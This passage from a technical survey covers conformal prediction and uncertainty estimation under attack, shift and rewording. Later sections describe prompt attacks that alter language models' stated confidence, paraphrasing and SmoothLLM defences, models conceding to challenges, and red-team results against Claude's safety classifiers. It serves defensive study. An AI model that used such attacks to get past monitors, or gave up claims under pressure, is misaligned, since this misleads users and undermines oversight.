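The developer calibrates on unattacked pictures and raises the threshold by the same rule. Suppose the scores in the example are such averages, with σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25. The 80% threshold then rises from 0.72 to 0.86, which adds "speed limit 80" to the set. Any true label that was in the set before the attack stays in it afterwards, so coverage remains at least 80%. In practice, the averages come from a limited number of noisy copies, which requires a further margin.

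In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that this method lost its target coverage under an L∞ attack of 8/255. This need not contradict the theorem, because an attack of that size on a 32-by-32 colour image can have an L2 norm of 1.74, which may put it well outside the ball that the threshold allowed for.

Ghosh and colleagues (2023) proposed a probabilistic version, in which the set must contain the true label under most perturbations instead of all of them. Their method takes a quantile of quantiles. For example, a developer could draw 100 random perturbations of each calibration picture, keep the 95th-smallest score and apply the usual rank rule to those scores. With a 90% target, about 90% of new pictures would then have the true label in their set under at least 95% of perturbations. Overall coverage under random noise would be at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 85%. Like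 a failure probability, this figure depends on the chosen noise distribution. It does not hold against an attacker, who can pick from the 5% of perturbations that the threshold ignores.

### Calibrating on attacked pictures

Qian and Xing attack the calibration pictures and then run split conformal prediction as usual. If the attacker uses the same method at the same strength, the new pictures are exchangeable with the calibration pictures. Nobody knows the attacker's strength in advance, so Qian and Xing also study how coverage changes when it differs from the strength used in calibration. Their theory predicts that a stronger attack during calibration raises coverage and a stronger attack on the new pictures lowers it.

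The results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 match this prediction. With a 90% target and calibration at 8/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. With calibration at 16/255, coverage stayed within the same limits for test attacks from 13/255 to 18/255.

However, the sets were very large unless the network also had adversarial training. The table gives results for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with calibration at 8/255. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

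| Data | Attack in training | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Set size, test attack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 8.0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 96.0% | 91.1% | 70.5 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 84.7% | 89.7% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12/255 | 82.6% | 91.4% | 3.1 |
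| TinyImageNet | None | 96.5% | 89.8% | 160.2 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 8/255 | 90.9% | 91.2% | 177.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 12/255 | 84.0% | 89.7% | 135.8 |

Qian and Xing conclude that adversarial training gives smaller prediction sets. This is clearly true on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but training at 8/255 made the sets larger on TinyImageNet, where all the sets contain most of the labels.

The table also contradicts the claim that weaker test attacks are always safer. On CIFAR-10, the network trained at 12/255 had 90% coverage under the attack used for calibration but only 70.7% under a much weaker one. This may be because all the attacks take a single gradient step, and a network trained on such attacks can learn to detect their traces. Attacked pictures would then get lower scores than nearly clean ones, making the threshold too low for the nearly clean ones. Calibrating only on attacked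 pictures may therefore reduce coverage in ordinary use. A developer could avoid this by calibrating separately on clean and attacked pictures and using the higher threshold.

### Sets that allow for a changed mix

Under covariate shift, the developer can keep the old calibration pictures and weight each one by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such pictures are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. Aolaritei and colleagues attribute this method to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019).

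Suppose the three highest scores in the example come from pictures taken at night, and the share of night pictures rises from 30% to 60%. A night picture has a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and a day picture 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The new picture counts too, with an infinite score because its true label is unknown. If it is a night picture, the weights add up to 7 × 0.57 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 12. Scores up to 0.72 have 67% of the weight and scores up to 0.94 have 83%, so the threshold for 80% coverage rises from 0.72 to 0.94.

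The method requires accurate likelihood ratios, which are hard to estimate for images. It also cannot help with images that have zero probability under the old data distribution, as adversarial images usually do, because their ratio is infinite and the prediction set then contains every label.

Cauchois and colleagues instead protect against every new distribution within a ball around the old one. They measure distance with an f-divergence, which averages a function of the likelihood ratio over the old data. One example is the chi-squared divergence,

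D = Σ (q − p)² / p

where p and q are the old and new probabilities of each kind of input. The worst distribution in the ball puts extra probability on exactly the inputs whose sets miss the true label. If coverage on the old data is c, this lowers it to c − √(D c(1 − c)). When the share of roadworks warnings rises from 5% to 40%, D is 2.58, and guaranteeing 90% coverage afterwards takes 99.6% coverage beforehand.

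The chi-squared divergence, like the total variation and Hellinger distances, is of little use when a new camera alters every picture slightly, because it can be infinite even when the scores change little. Smoothing handles such changes but, unlike these measures, does not handle a change in the mix of pictures.

### One threshold for both kinds of change

Aolaritei and colleagues combine the two kinds of protection by applying the Lévy–Prokhorov distance to the scores, with η as the limit on small moves and ρ as the fraction of scores that may move anywhere. To keep coverage at 1 − α, the developer uses

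threshold = (quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + ρ) + η

apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. The worst allowed shift first raises every score by η, which the added η cancels. It then takes a fraction ρ of the scores from just below the threshold and moves them above it. This lowers coverage by ρ, from 1 − α + ρ to 1 − α.

With ρ = 0 this is an attack-style budget, and with η = 0 only the quantile level rises, as it does for a divergence ball. In the ten-score example with an 80% target, ρ = 10% raises the threshold from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding η = 0.03 raises it to 0.97, so the set contains all four labels. Raising η to 0.06 would bring the threshold to 1, and every set would contain every label. If ρ is as large as α, the required level reaches 100%, so raising the quantile level alone cannot guarantee 90% coverage after a shift that moves more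 than 10% of the scores arbitrarily.

If the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most k times the distance the picture moves, then the limit η on changes to the score is k times the largest movement. Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and ImageNet by adding random noise to the pictures and mislabeling up to 5% of them. The bounds on k were too loose, so they used k = 2 because it gave valid coverage in every test. Their sets were about as large as those of the chi-squared method on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. Since they chose k by its results, the experiment shows that the formula can work well but does not confirm a guarantee made in advance.

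### Wildlife photographs from new cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues also tested a natural shift, using the iWildCam collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They calibrated on photographs from the same cameras as the training photographs, but taken on different dates, and tested on photographs from new cameras. The background, lighting, viewing angle and mix of animals differ between cameras.

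Ordinary split conformal prediction missed its 90% target. Many combinations of η between 0 and 2 and ρ between 0 and 2% reached it, and a larger value of one allowed a smaller value of the other. The smallest sets that reached the target had about seven of the 182 possible labels. The values of η are in units of the score, which is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, so adding 2 to the threshold lowers the probability a label needs by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

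These results show that some budget fits the shift, but not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. Aolaritei and colleagues found the suitable combinations of η and ρ by measuring coverage on labelled photographs from the new cameras. A developer with such labels could calibrate on them directly. The researchers leave the automatic choice of η and ρ to future work.

### The ImageNet-C comparison

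In August 2026, Long and colleagues compared several of these budgets on corrupted images. They calibrated a ResNet-152 on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested it on versions of the other 49,000 corrupted with Gaussian noise, motion blur or fog, each at five severities. They repeated every test with 200 random calibration sets. The target coverage was 90%, and β was 10% for the two-level methods.

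Without an allowance for shift, coverage fell from 87% to 50% as Gaussian noise rose from severity 1 to severity 5. The table lists the results for the mildest motion blur in order of coverage. "Small movements" means a budget with only η.

| Method | η | ρ | Average coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Median set size | Trials in which sets contain all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
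| Ordinary split conformal | – | – | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Mixed budget, average guarantee | 0.002 | 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Small movements, two-level, added margin | 0.008 | – | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Small movements, two-level, raised level | 0.008 | – | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| Mixed budget, two-level, raised level | 0.002 | 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Mixed budget, two-level, added margin | 0.002 | 0.02 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34.0% |

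The methods with a raised level allow for an unlucky calibration set by adding 3.4 points to the quantile level. Those with an added margin instead add a constant, here 0.02, to the threshold. Choosing a margin that is guaranteed to be large enough would require a lower bound on the density of the scores, which is rarely known, so Long and colleagues reused the smallest margin that had worked on clean pictures. The lack of a guarantee explains why one of the added-margin methods reached 90% coverage with only 73% of calibration sets, despite its two-level aim.

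When both budgets come with the same two-level guarantee and a raised level, the prediction sets have 4.4 labels for small movements and 6.8 for the mixed budget. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixed budget also had higher coverage. The mixed budget's sets of 2.5 labels don't show that it is more efficient, because the method that produced them guarantees only average coverage and failed to reach 90% with a quarter of the calibration sets.

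Set size rises with coverage in every row of the table. Each method uses one threshold on the same score, and a given threshold produces the same sets however it was chosen. A better budget can therefore only bring the threshold closer to the value needed for the new data.

### What small-movement budgets do under corruption

The two parts of the budget, η and ρ, raise the threshold at different rates. Long and colleagues varied both on images at severity 2, using the two-level mixed method. Set size grew steeply with η and, as long as η was small, much more gently with ρ. They recommend providing most of the robustness through ρ.

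The sets grow steeply because the score cannot exceed 1. If the threshold is 0.97, a label needs a probability of at least 3%, so a set can hold at most 33 labels. Adding 0.02 lowers the requirement to 1% and allows up to 100 labels, and adding 0.03 includes all 1,000. Raising the quantile level instead only moves the threshold to a higher calibration score, which is still below 1 unless the level goes past the highest calibration score. A constant margin of 0.03 caused the same problem on clean pictures, where it included all labels in 6% of trials and raised the average set size from 3.0 to 63.1.

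An attack-style budget is therefore a risky way to prepare for corruption when the score has an upper limit. Blur can leave easy pictures almost unaffected while making some hard ones unrecognisable, and an η large enough for the hard pictures raises the threshold for all of them. A small η can still work under mild blur, as it did in the table, but the developer chose that value without deriving it from any limit on what blur does to pixels.

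This disadvantage disappears for scores without an upper limit. Long and colleagues also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming a constant speed and heading. The score is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, and the prediction set is a circle. They calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning:

| Method | Budget | Average coverage | Radius |
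|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | None | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Mixed budget, average guarantee | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| Small movements, two-level, raised level | η = 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| Mixed budget, two-level, raised level | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

Every budget just large enough to reach 90% average coverage gave a radius of 30 to 31 metres, so η and ρ were interchangeable. Some shifts needed no budget. Between Boston and Singapore, for example, the 90th-percentile error fell only from 23.9 to 23.7 metres.

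The ImageNet-C results also depend on the budget, which Long and colleagues set at η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 so that the mixed method with the average guarantee would reach 90% coverage at severity 1. Its success at that severity is therefore partly a result of this choice, and choosing a budget the same way elsewhere would require labelled corrupted images. With the same budget, the two-level mixed method with a raised level maintained coverage at severities 1 and 2 for all three corruptions. At higher severities, no fixed budget was reliable. The version with an added margin lost coverage most slowly, but only by returning sets that contained all the labels.

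These failures are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee coverage only for shifts within the budget, but they show how easily a shift can exceed it. If η is 0, a drop in coverage from 90% to 50% requires ρ to be at least 40%, and no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage when ρ is that large. A larger η could in principle account for the drop, but with this score, raising η soon makes the prediction set include every label.

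### When nobody knows the size of the shift

A developer who can label some of the new data does not need a shift budget. Calibrating on those labeled examples restores exchangeability, which again guarantees average coverage, even if the model is out of date. Coverage can still be uneven across inputs, because the sets may be needlessly large for familiar inputs and miss the true label for unfamiliar ones.

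The audited method of Zhou and colleagues addresses this with a second model, the audit model, that predicts when the old one will be wrong. The developer splits the new labelled data in half and, for one half, records whether each of the old model's answers is right. The audit model learns to predict this from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence. Learning to recognise mistakes is easier than retraining the whole model, so it needs fewer labels. The developer uses the other half of the data for calibration.

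When there are only two labels, the audit model's estimate can replace the old model's confidence. Suppose the old model assigns a 99% probability to "tumour" for a tissue slide, but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that this label is right. The method then uses probabilities of 60% for "tumour" and 40% for "no tumour", so the prediction set is more likely to include both labels.

Another version keeps the old scores but groups inputs by how reliable the audit model considers the old model's answers. In its simplest form, it calibrates one threshold for answers with an estimated chance of at most 70% of being right, and another for the rest. This guarantees coverage in each of these groups. For groups based on the true chance of being right, the guarantee weakens with every input that the audit model puts in the wrong group:

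coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs in the true group)

If the unreliable group makes up 20% of inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, a 90% target guarantees only 79% coverage in the unreliable group.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, 90% from the training hospital and 10% from another. They used 200 to 2,000 labelled slides. All methods reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90% on slides where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions had higher coverage on those slides, with sets of about the same average size. Retraining the model gave larger sets that differed little between reliable and unreliable cases. The results were similar on a mixture of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures with severely reduced contrast.

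The method makes no assumption about how the old data differ from the new, but the new data must stay the same after calibration. Zhou and colleagues mention fraud detection as a motivating case, because fraudsters keep changing their tactics. In fraud detection, the calibration labels may be out of date by the time the system uses them. The experiments did not include anyone who adapts to the audit model.

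Pseudo-calibration needs no new labels because it calibrates on the labels that the model predicts for the new data, treating them as true. If a share e of them are wrong, the sets contain the true label at least 1 − α − e of the time. With a 4% error rate, the developer can therefore guarantee 90% coverage by aiming for 94%. If the error rate is above 10%, no target can guarantee 90% coverage, and the same is true when ρ is large.

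The developer also has to know e, which again requires estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. A strong attack defeats the method just as it defeats confidence-based estimators. Confident wrong labels produce low calibration scores and a low threshold, so the sets leave out the true labels.

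## Language models under rewording, new domains and attack

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A pixel's value can change by 0.01, but the smallest edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. The size of an edit also has little to do with its effect. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a question about a drug adds two letters and reverses the right answer. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Name the playwright behind *Hamlet*" have the same answer, though the only word they share is the play's title.

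Researchers therefore replace the perturbation ball with a set of texts that have the same meaning. Paraphrases and typing errors count as benign variation. A change of subject, such as from trivia to mathematics, is a distribution shift. An attack is a prompt written or optimised to make the model's answer or confidence wrong.

"Same meaning" is harder to define than a norm, because two people who compute an L∞ distance get the same number but may disagree about whether two questions are equivalent. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, accept an altered prompt if a similarity score is above a threshold. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, require the set of correct answers to stay the same. Neither rule defines a boundary as precisely as a norm does, so an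 error rate under rewording depends on who or what judged the rewordings.

### Reading a language model's uncertainty

Bakman and colleagues compare 19 ways to score the uncertainty of an answer. Some use token probabilities. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their logarithms is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Other methods measure agreement among several sampled answers. Semantic entropy combines both ideas by grouping answers that mean the same and computing the entropy over the groups. If four of six equally weighted answers give the year 1912 and two give 1913, the entropy is 0.64, and if all six agree it is zero. A third group of methods prompts the model to state whether its answer is true or to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. The remaining methods use the network's internal values, which requires access to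 the model.

Most of these scores are not probabilities of being right, so researchers usually test how well the scores rank answers instead of how well they are calibrated. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%.

### Typing errors and paraphrases

Small, accidental changes to the input do little harm to most of these scores. Bakman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with one or two random typing errors added to the questions. Most methods ranked answers about as well as before. Putting three earlier questions and answers in front of the question also made little difference, except to one method based on the network's internal attention values.

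Accuracy is somewhat more sensitive to rewording. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrasing did comparatively little harm to most models, with several effects close to zero, but changing individual words consistently lowered performance. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was less robust to rewording the request for a confidence (average robustness score 0.913) than to rewording the request for an answer (0.986). Models with up to 32 billion weights were less consistent.

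An average effect near zero can still hide large changes on single questions. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, treat such changes as a generalisation error. The right answer depends on what a question means, but a model learns from particular strings of words. If its answers vary with the wording, it has overfitted to the wording. Cox and colleagues define the model's real answer distribution for a question as the average over its m possible wordings:

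Q(question) = (1/m) × Σ Q(wording i)

To estimate it, they generate paraphrases, sample answers to each and pool them. They then turn the answers into vectors and split the variance in two:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

The table gives the AUROC with total variance as the uncertainty score. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but AUROC measures ranking. "6 × 2" means six wordings with two answers each.

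| Model | Wordings × answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 × 6 | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 × 1 | 84.9% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 × 12 | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 × 2 | 86.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 1 × 12 | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 6 × 2 | 83.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 2, base version | 1 × 12 | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2, base version | 6 × 2 | 88.1% | 77.9% |

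For GPT-3.5, one answer to each of six wordings was slightly more informative than twelve answers to one wording, and accuracy did not fall. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, also improved the ranking but lowered accuracy.

The base version of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, gained almost nothing. The chat version, trained further on human feedback, gained four to five points but still did worse than the base version did with a single wording. Cox and colleagues suggest that the further training makes a model overfit to wording, because differences between wordings make up a larger share of the chat version's variance. With two wordings and six answers each, for example, the share is 38%, compared with 34% for the base version. But that share would also rise if the further training only made repeated answers to the same wording more alike. Paraphrasing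 helps under either explanation. However, the models are old, and the formula counts every wording equally, while real users prefer some wordings to others.

### Prediction sets from paraphrases

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same averaging to build prediction sets for multiple-choice questions. Suppose an option gets a probability of 0.70, 0.55 or 0.40, depending on the wording. Its nonconformity score is then 0.30, 0.45 or 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.50 the set includes the option for the first two wordings but not the third. Averaging gives a score of 0.45 whichever wording the user typed, as long as the method generates the same three each time. Split conformal prediction then sets the threshold as usual.

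If the calibration questions and the new questions go through the same rewording, they stay exchangeable and the coverage guarantee holds. The harder case is rewording at test time only, when a developer calibrates on original questions and users then phrase theirs differently. Xin and colleagues prove that coverage survives if the paraphraser T satisfies

T(· | x′) = T(· | x) for almost every paraphrase x′ that T produces from x

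The condition requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase give the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. The method paraphrases every question before scoring it, so when the condition holds, a reworded question has the same distribution of scores as the original. A paraphraser that drops a detail or makes the language more formal each time breaks the condition. Xin and colleagues also bound the loss of coverage when the condition holds only approximately.

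The second part of their full method is a small network trained on labelled questions to predict the right option from the language model's internal values. The table separates the two parts for Qwen3-8B, with rewording only at test time. The coverage target is 90%, each question has six options, and the figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Source of the probabilities | Wordings | Coverage | Options per set | Options that change when the question is reworded |
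|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Small network | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Small network | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the reduction in set size comes from the small network, which is right about 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the language model's own probabilities. Averaging over paraphrases makes the network's sets slightly smaller and more stable. Averaging the language model's own probabilities instead lowers coverage to 86.1% and makes the sets less stable.

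The theorem's proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from, so plain averaging should also have kept its coverage if the condition had held. Since it fell short, the paraphrasing in the experiment probably didn't satisfy the condition. If so, the small network's 89.8% is a good empirical result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The network trained on about 4,000 labelled questions from each benchmark, so the result doesn't extend to a new subject.

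Xin and colleagues also tried using the highest score among the paraphrases instead of the average. In the version of the method whose threshold varies by question type, this raised coverage under test-only rewording from 90.1% to 93.0% but made the sets larger.

### Thresholds and coverage on new subjects

A system that flags doubtful answers needs a threshold, which the developer chooses using a set of labelled questions. Bakman and colleagues tested thresholds chosen on questions about a different subject from those the system later answers. They set each threshold on 500 questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share it caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the gap between the target and measured shares for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. Natural Questions is another set of factual questions, and Eccentricity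 and Degree Matrix both measure agreement among sampled answers.

| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Eccentricity | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Degree Matrix | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

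With a gap of 25 points, a developer who wants to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%. Asking the model whether its answer is true works as well as semantic entropy when the threshold comes from the same subject, so a test on one subject would not reveal how the two methods differ under a shift. Stated confidence has a large gap even without a shift, probably because models return only a few distinct values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

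Bakman and colleagues write that only three methods kept the gap below 10 points in every setting for both models. But by their own figures, a variant of Eccentricity that scores each answer separately also did, with a maximum gap of 9.8 points.

Coverage drops in a similar way. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) propose a training method for language models that uses prediction sets to decide how many answers to sample. The sets contain the most frequent answers, up to a calibrated threshold. In one test, they trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, with a coverage target of 88%, and then gave it harder questions. The lower bound in the table is the target minus both the estimated total variation distance and a small correction for sample size.

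| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

On the science questions, the sets miss the right answer 29.6% of the time, more than twice as often as on GSM8K. Measured coverage is above the lower bound in every row, but the bound is not a guarantee. The theorem uses the distance between the two distributions of questions and answers. School mathematics and graduate science hardly overlap, so that distance is close to 1 and the true bound is close to zero. Fayyazi and colleagues instead estimate the distance from a few summary features, such as the share of questions the model solves. A distance between summaries can never exceed the full distance and may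 be much smaller.

The measured levels also need some caution, and the direction of the change is more believable than its exact size. Elsewhere the paper lists a target of 84% for GSM8K at the same stage of training. Its rule for choosing targets also implies that, before training, the model found the right answer to only about 57% of the science questions in 32 attempts. An answer that never comes up can't be in the set unless the threshold is at its maximum, so 70.4% coverage would require training on school mathematics to have helped a great deal with graduate science. If the aim is to estimate accuracy instead of coverage, agreement between several fine-tuned models can sometimes provide an estimate without labels.

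### Stated confidence under attack

Obadinma and Zhu measured how stated confidence responds to attacks. They first used an existing collection of film reviews altered to make models misjudge whether a review is positive, not to change their confidence. Accuracy fell, but average confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu count this as robustness, but it is a failure for users who rely on confidence to spot errors, because confidence barely falls when more answers are wrong.

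Another test removed words from questions, starting with the most important. Answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Confidence scores that depend so little on the question are poor indicators of whether the answer is right.

They then tested attacks that aim to lower confidence, using medical questions, questions about common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning questions. The table gives averages over these questions and several ways of asking a model for its confidence.

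| Change to the prompt | Model | Average fall in confidence | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits to the question, first attack | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 points | 22.2% |
| Small edits to the question, second attack | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.0% |
| Added text, optimised | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 points | 55.9% |
| Added text, random words | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 points | 45.2% |
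| Added text, optimised | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Added text, random words | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 points | 5.9% |

Some effects are much larger than the averages. In one combination of model, questions and prompting method, the optimised text lowered average confidence by 29.5 points. One kind of small edit lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13.3% of its right answers, and another lowered it by 6.6 points and changed 25.0%.

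The random words, used as a control, changed nearly as many of Llama-3-8B's right answers as the optimised text did, so most of those changes did not require an attacker. But the fall in confidence came almost entirely from the optimisation. A study that reported only changed answers would have mistaken the model's ordinary fragility for an effect of the attack.

All these attacks lower confidence, which could make a system withhold answers it should give. An attacker who wants people to believe a wrong answer would try to raise confidence instead, as Galil and El-Yaniv did for wrong answers about images. Obadinma and Zhu did not test raising confidence, and argue that it has less room to rise because the models' confidence is already high.

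Success rates for attacks also depend on wording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures how often models concede when someone challenges their claims. On paraphrased challenges, Qwen 3 32B conceded at least partly in 50% to 68% of cases, depending on the comparison, and fully in 6% to 14%. Results for individual items agreed only moderately between one wording and two paraphrases of it, although broad rankings stayed stable. A success rate from a single wording can therefore help compare models, but it is a poor guide to which claims they will maintain when challenged.

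### The same methods under all three changes

Among the studies covered here, only Bakman and colleagues tested the same methods on typing errors, new subjects and misleading prompts. Their attack, an added instruction that pushes the model to sound certain, made the uncertainty scores worse at ranking answers for several combinations of model and question set. Scores based on token probabilities worsened most on GPT-4o-mini, and scores based on agreement among sampled answers were least affected. A plausible reason is that the instruction can raise the probability of each token without making separately sampled answers agree more.

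A method that resisted one change did not necessarily resist another. The methods differed little under typing errors. Degree Matrix was among the methods that held up best against the misleading prompt, but its threshold transferred poorly from mathematics to trivia. Semantic entropy's threshold transferred well, but it was among the methods that the prompt hurt most on GPT-4o-mini. Eccentricity is the safest choice on this evidence, which comes from two fairly small models.

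The attack was also mild and was not designed specifically to defeat agreement. If an attacker could push every sampled answer towards the same wrong answer, agreement would be high and the score would indicate certainty, in the same way that strong attacks on images made two networks agree on the same wrong label.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

Neither Cox and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues tested their averaging against an attacker. It could help in principle, because a paraphraser that kept only the meaning of a question would produce the same paraphrases from a misleading wording as from an honest one. But Xin and colleagues' condition covers only wordings that the paraphraser produces, and an attacker can choose others. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve an added instruction to sound certain, because the instruction is part of the text's meaning.

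Obadinma and Zhu tested a simpler defence against a more natural-sounding version of the optimised text. It paraphrases each prompt once before Llama-3-8B answers. Over nine combinations of question set and prompting method, the attack lowered average confidence by 3.9 points without paraphrasing and 8.6 points with it. With SmoothLLM, a defence that alters the prompt at random, the drop was 2.9 points. Two filters for suspicious prompts missed most of the attacked ones in most cases. Averaging over many paraphrases might work better than using one, because it would even out random differences between wordings, but it would not remove an effect that most of the paraphrases share.

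Both defences also changed the stated confidence on ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing changed it on 34% to 92% of them, depending on the combination, and SmoothLLM on 72% to 100%. The average shifts largely cancelled out over the nine combinations, but with paraphrasing, the shifts in individual combinations ranged from a fall of 7.9 points to a rise of 24.8. A developer who turns on such a defence therefore has to choose confidence thresholds again, using prompts that have passed through it.

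### Monitors with two error rates

Some systems add a separate classifier that monitors a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. The classifier can refuse a harmless request or let an attack through, so each kind of error needs its own rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports both rates for monitors built to protect Claude. In the final system, a first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system running in the background. The attack figure is the rate at which testers discovered high-risk vulnerabilities.

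| System | Extra computation | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Rate of discovering high-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Final two-stage system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The final system cut the discovery rate by 43% but refused about a third more of the ordinary traffic. Cost aside, someone who looked only at ordinary traffic would prefer the earlier classifier.

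The two rates also differ in kind. The refusal rate is a frequency over real requests, so more traffic would make the estimate more precise. Some refused requests were presumably harmful, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The discovery rate depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they kept trying. Testers took 30 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in the most resistant system, and a different team might need more time or less.
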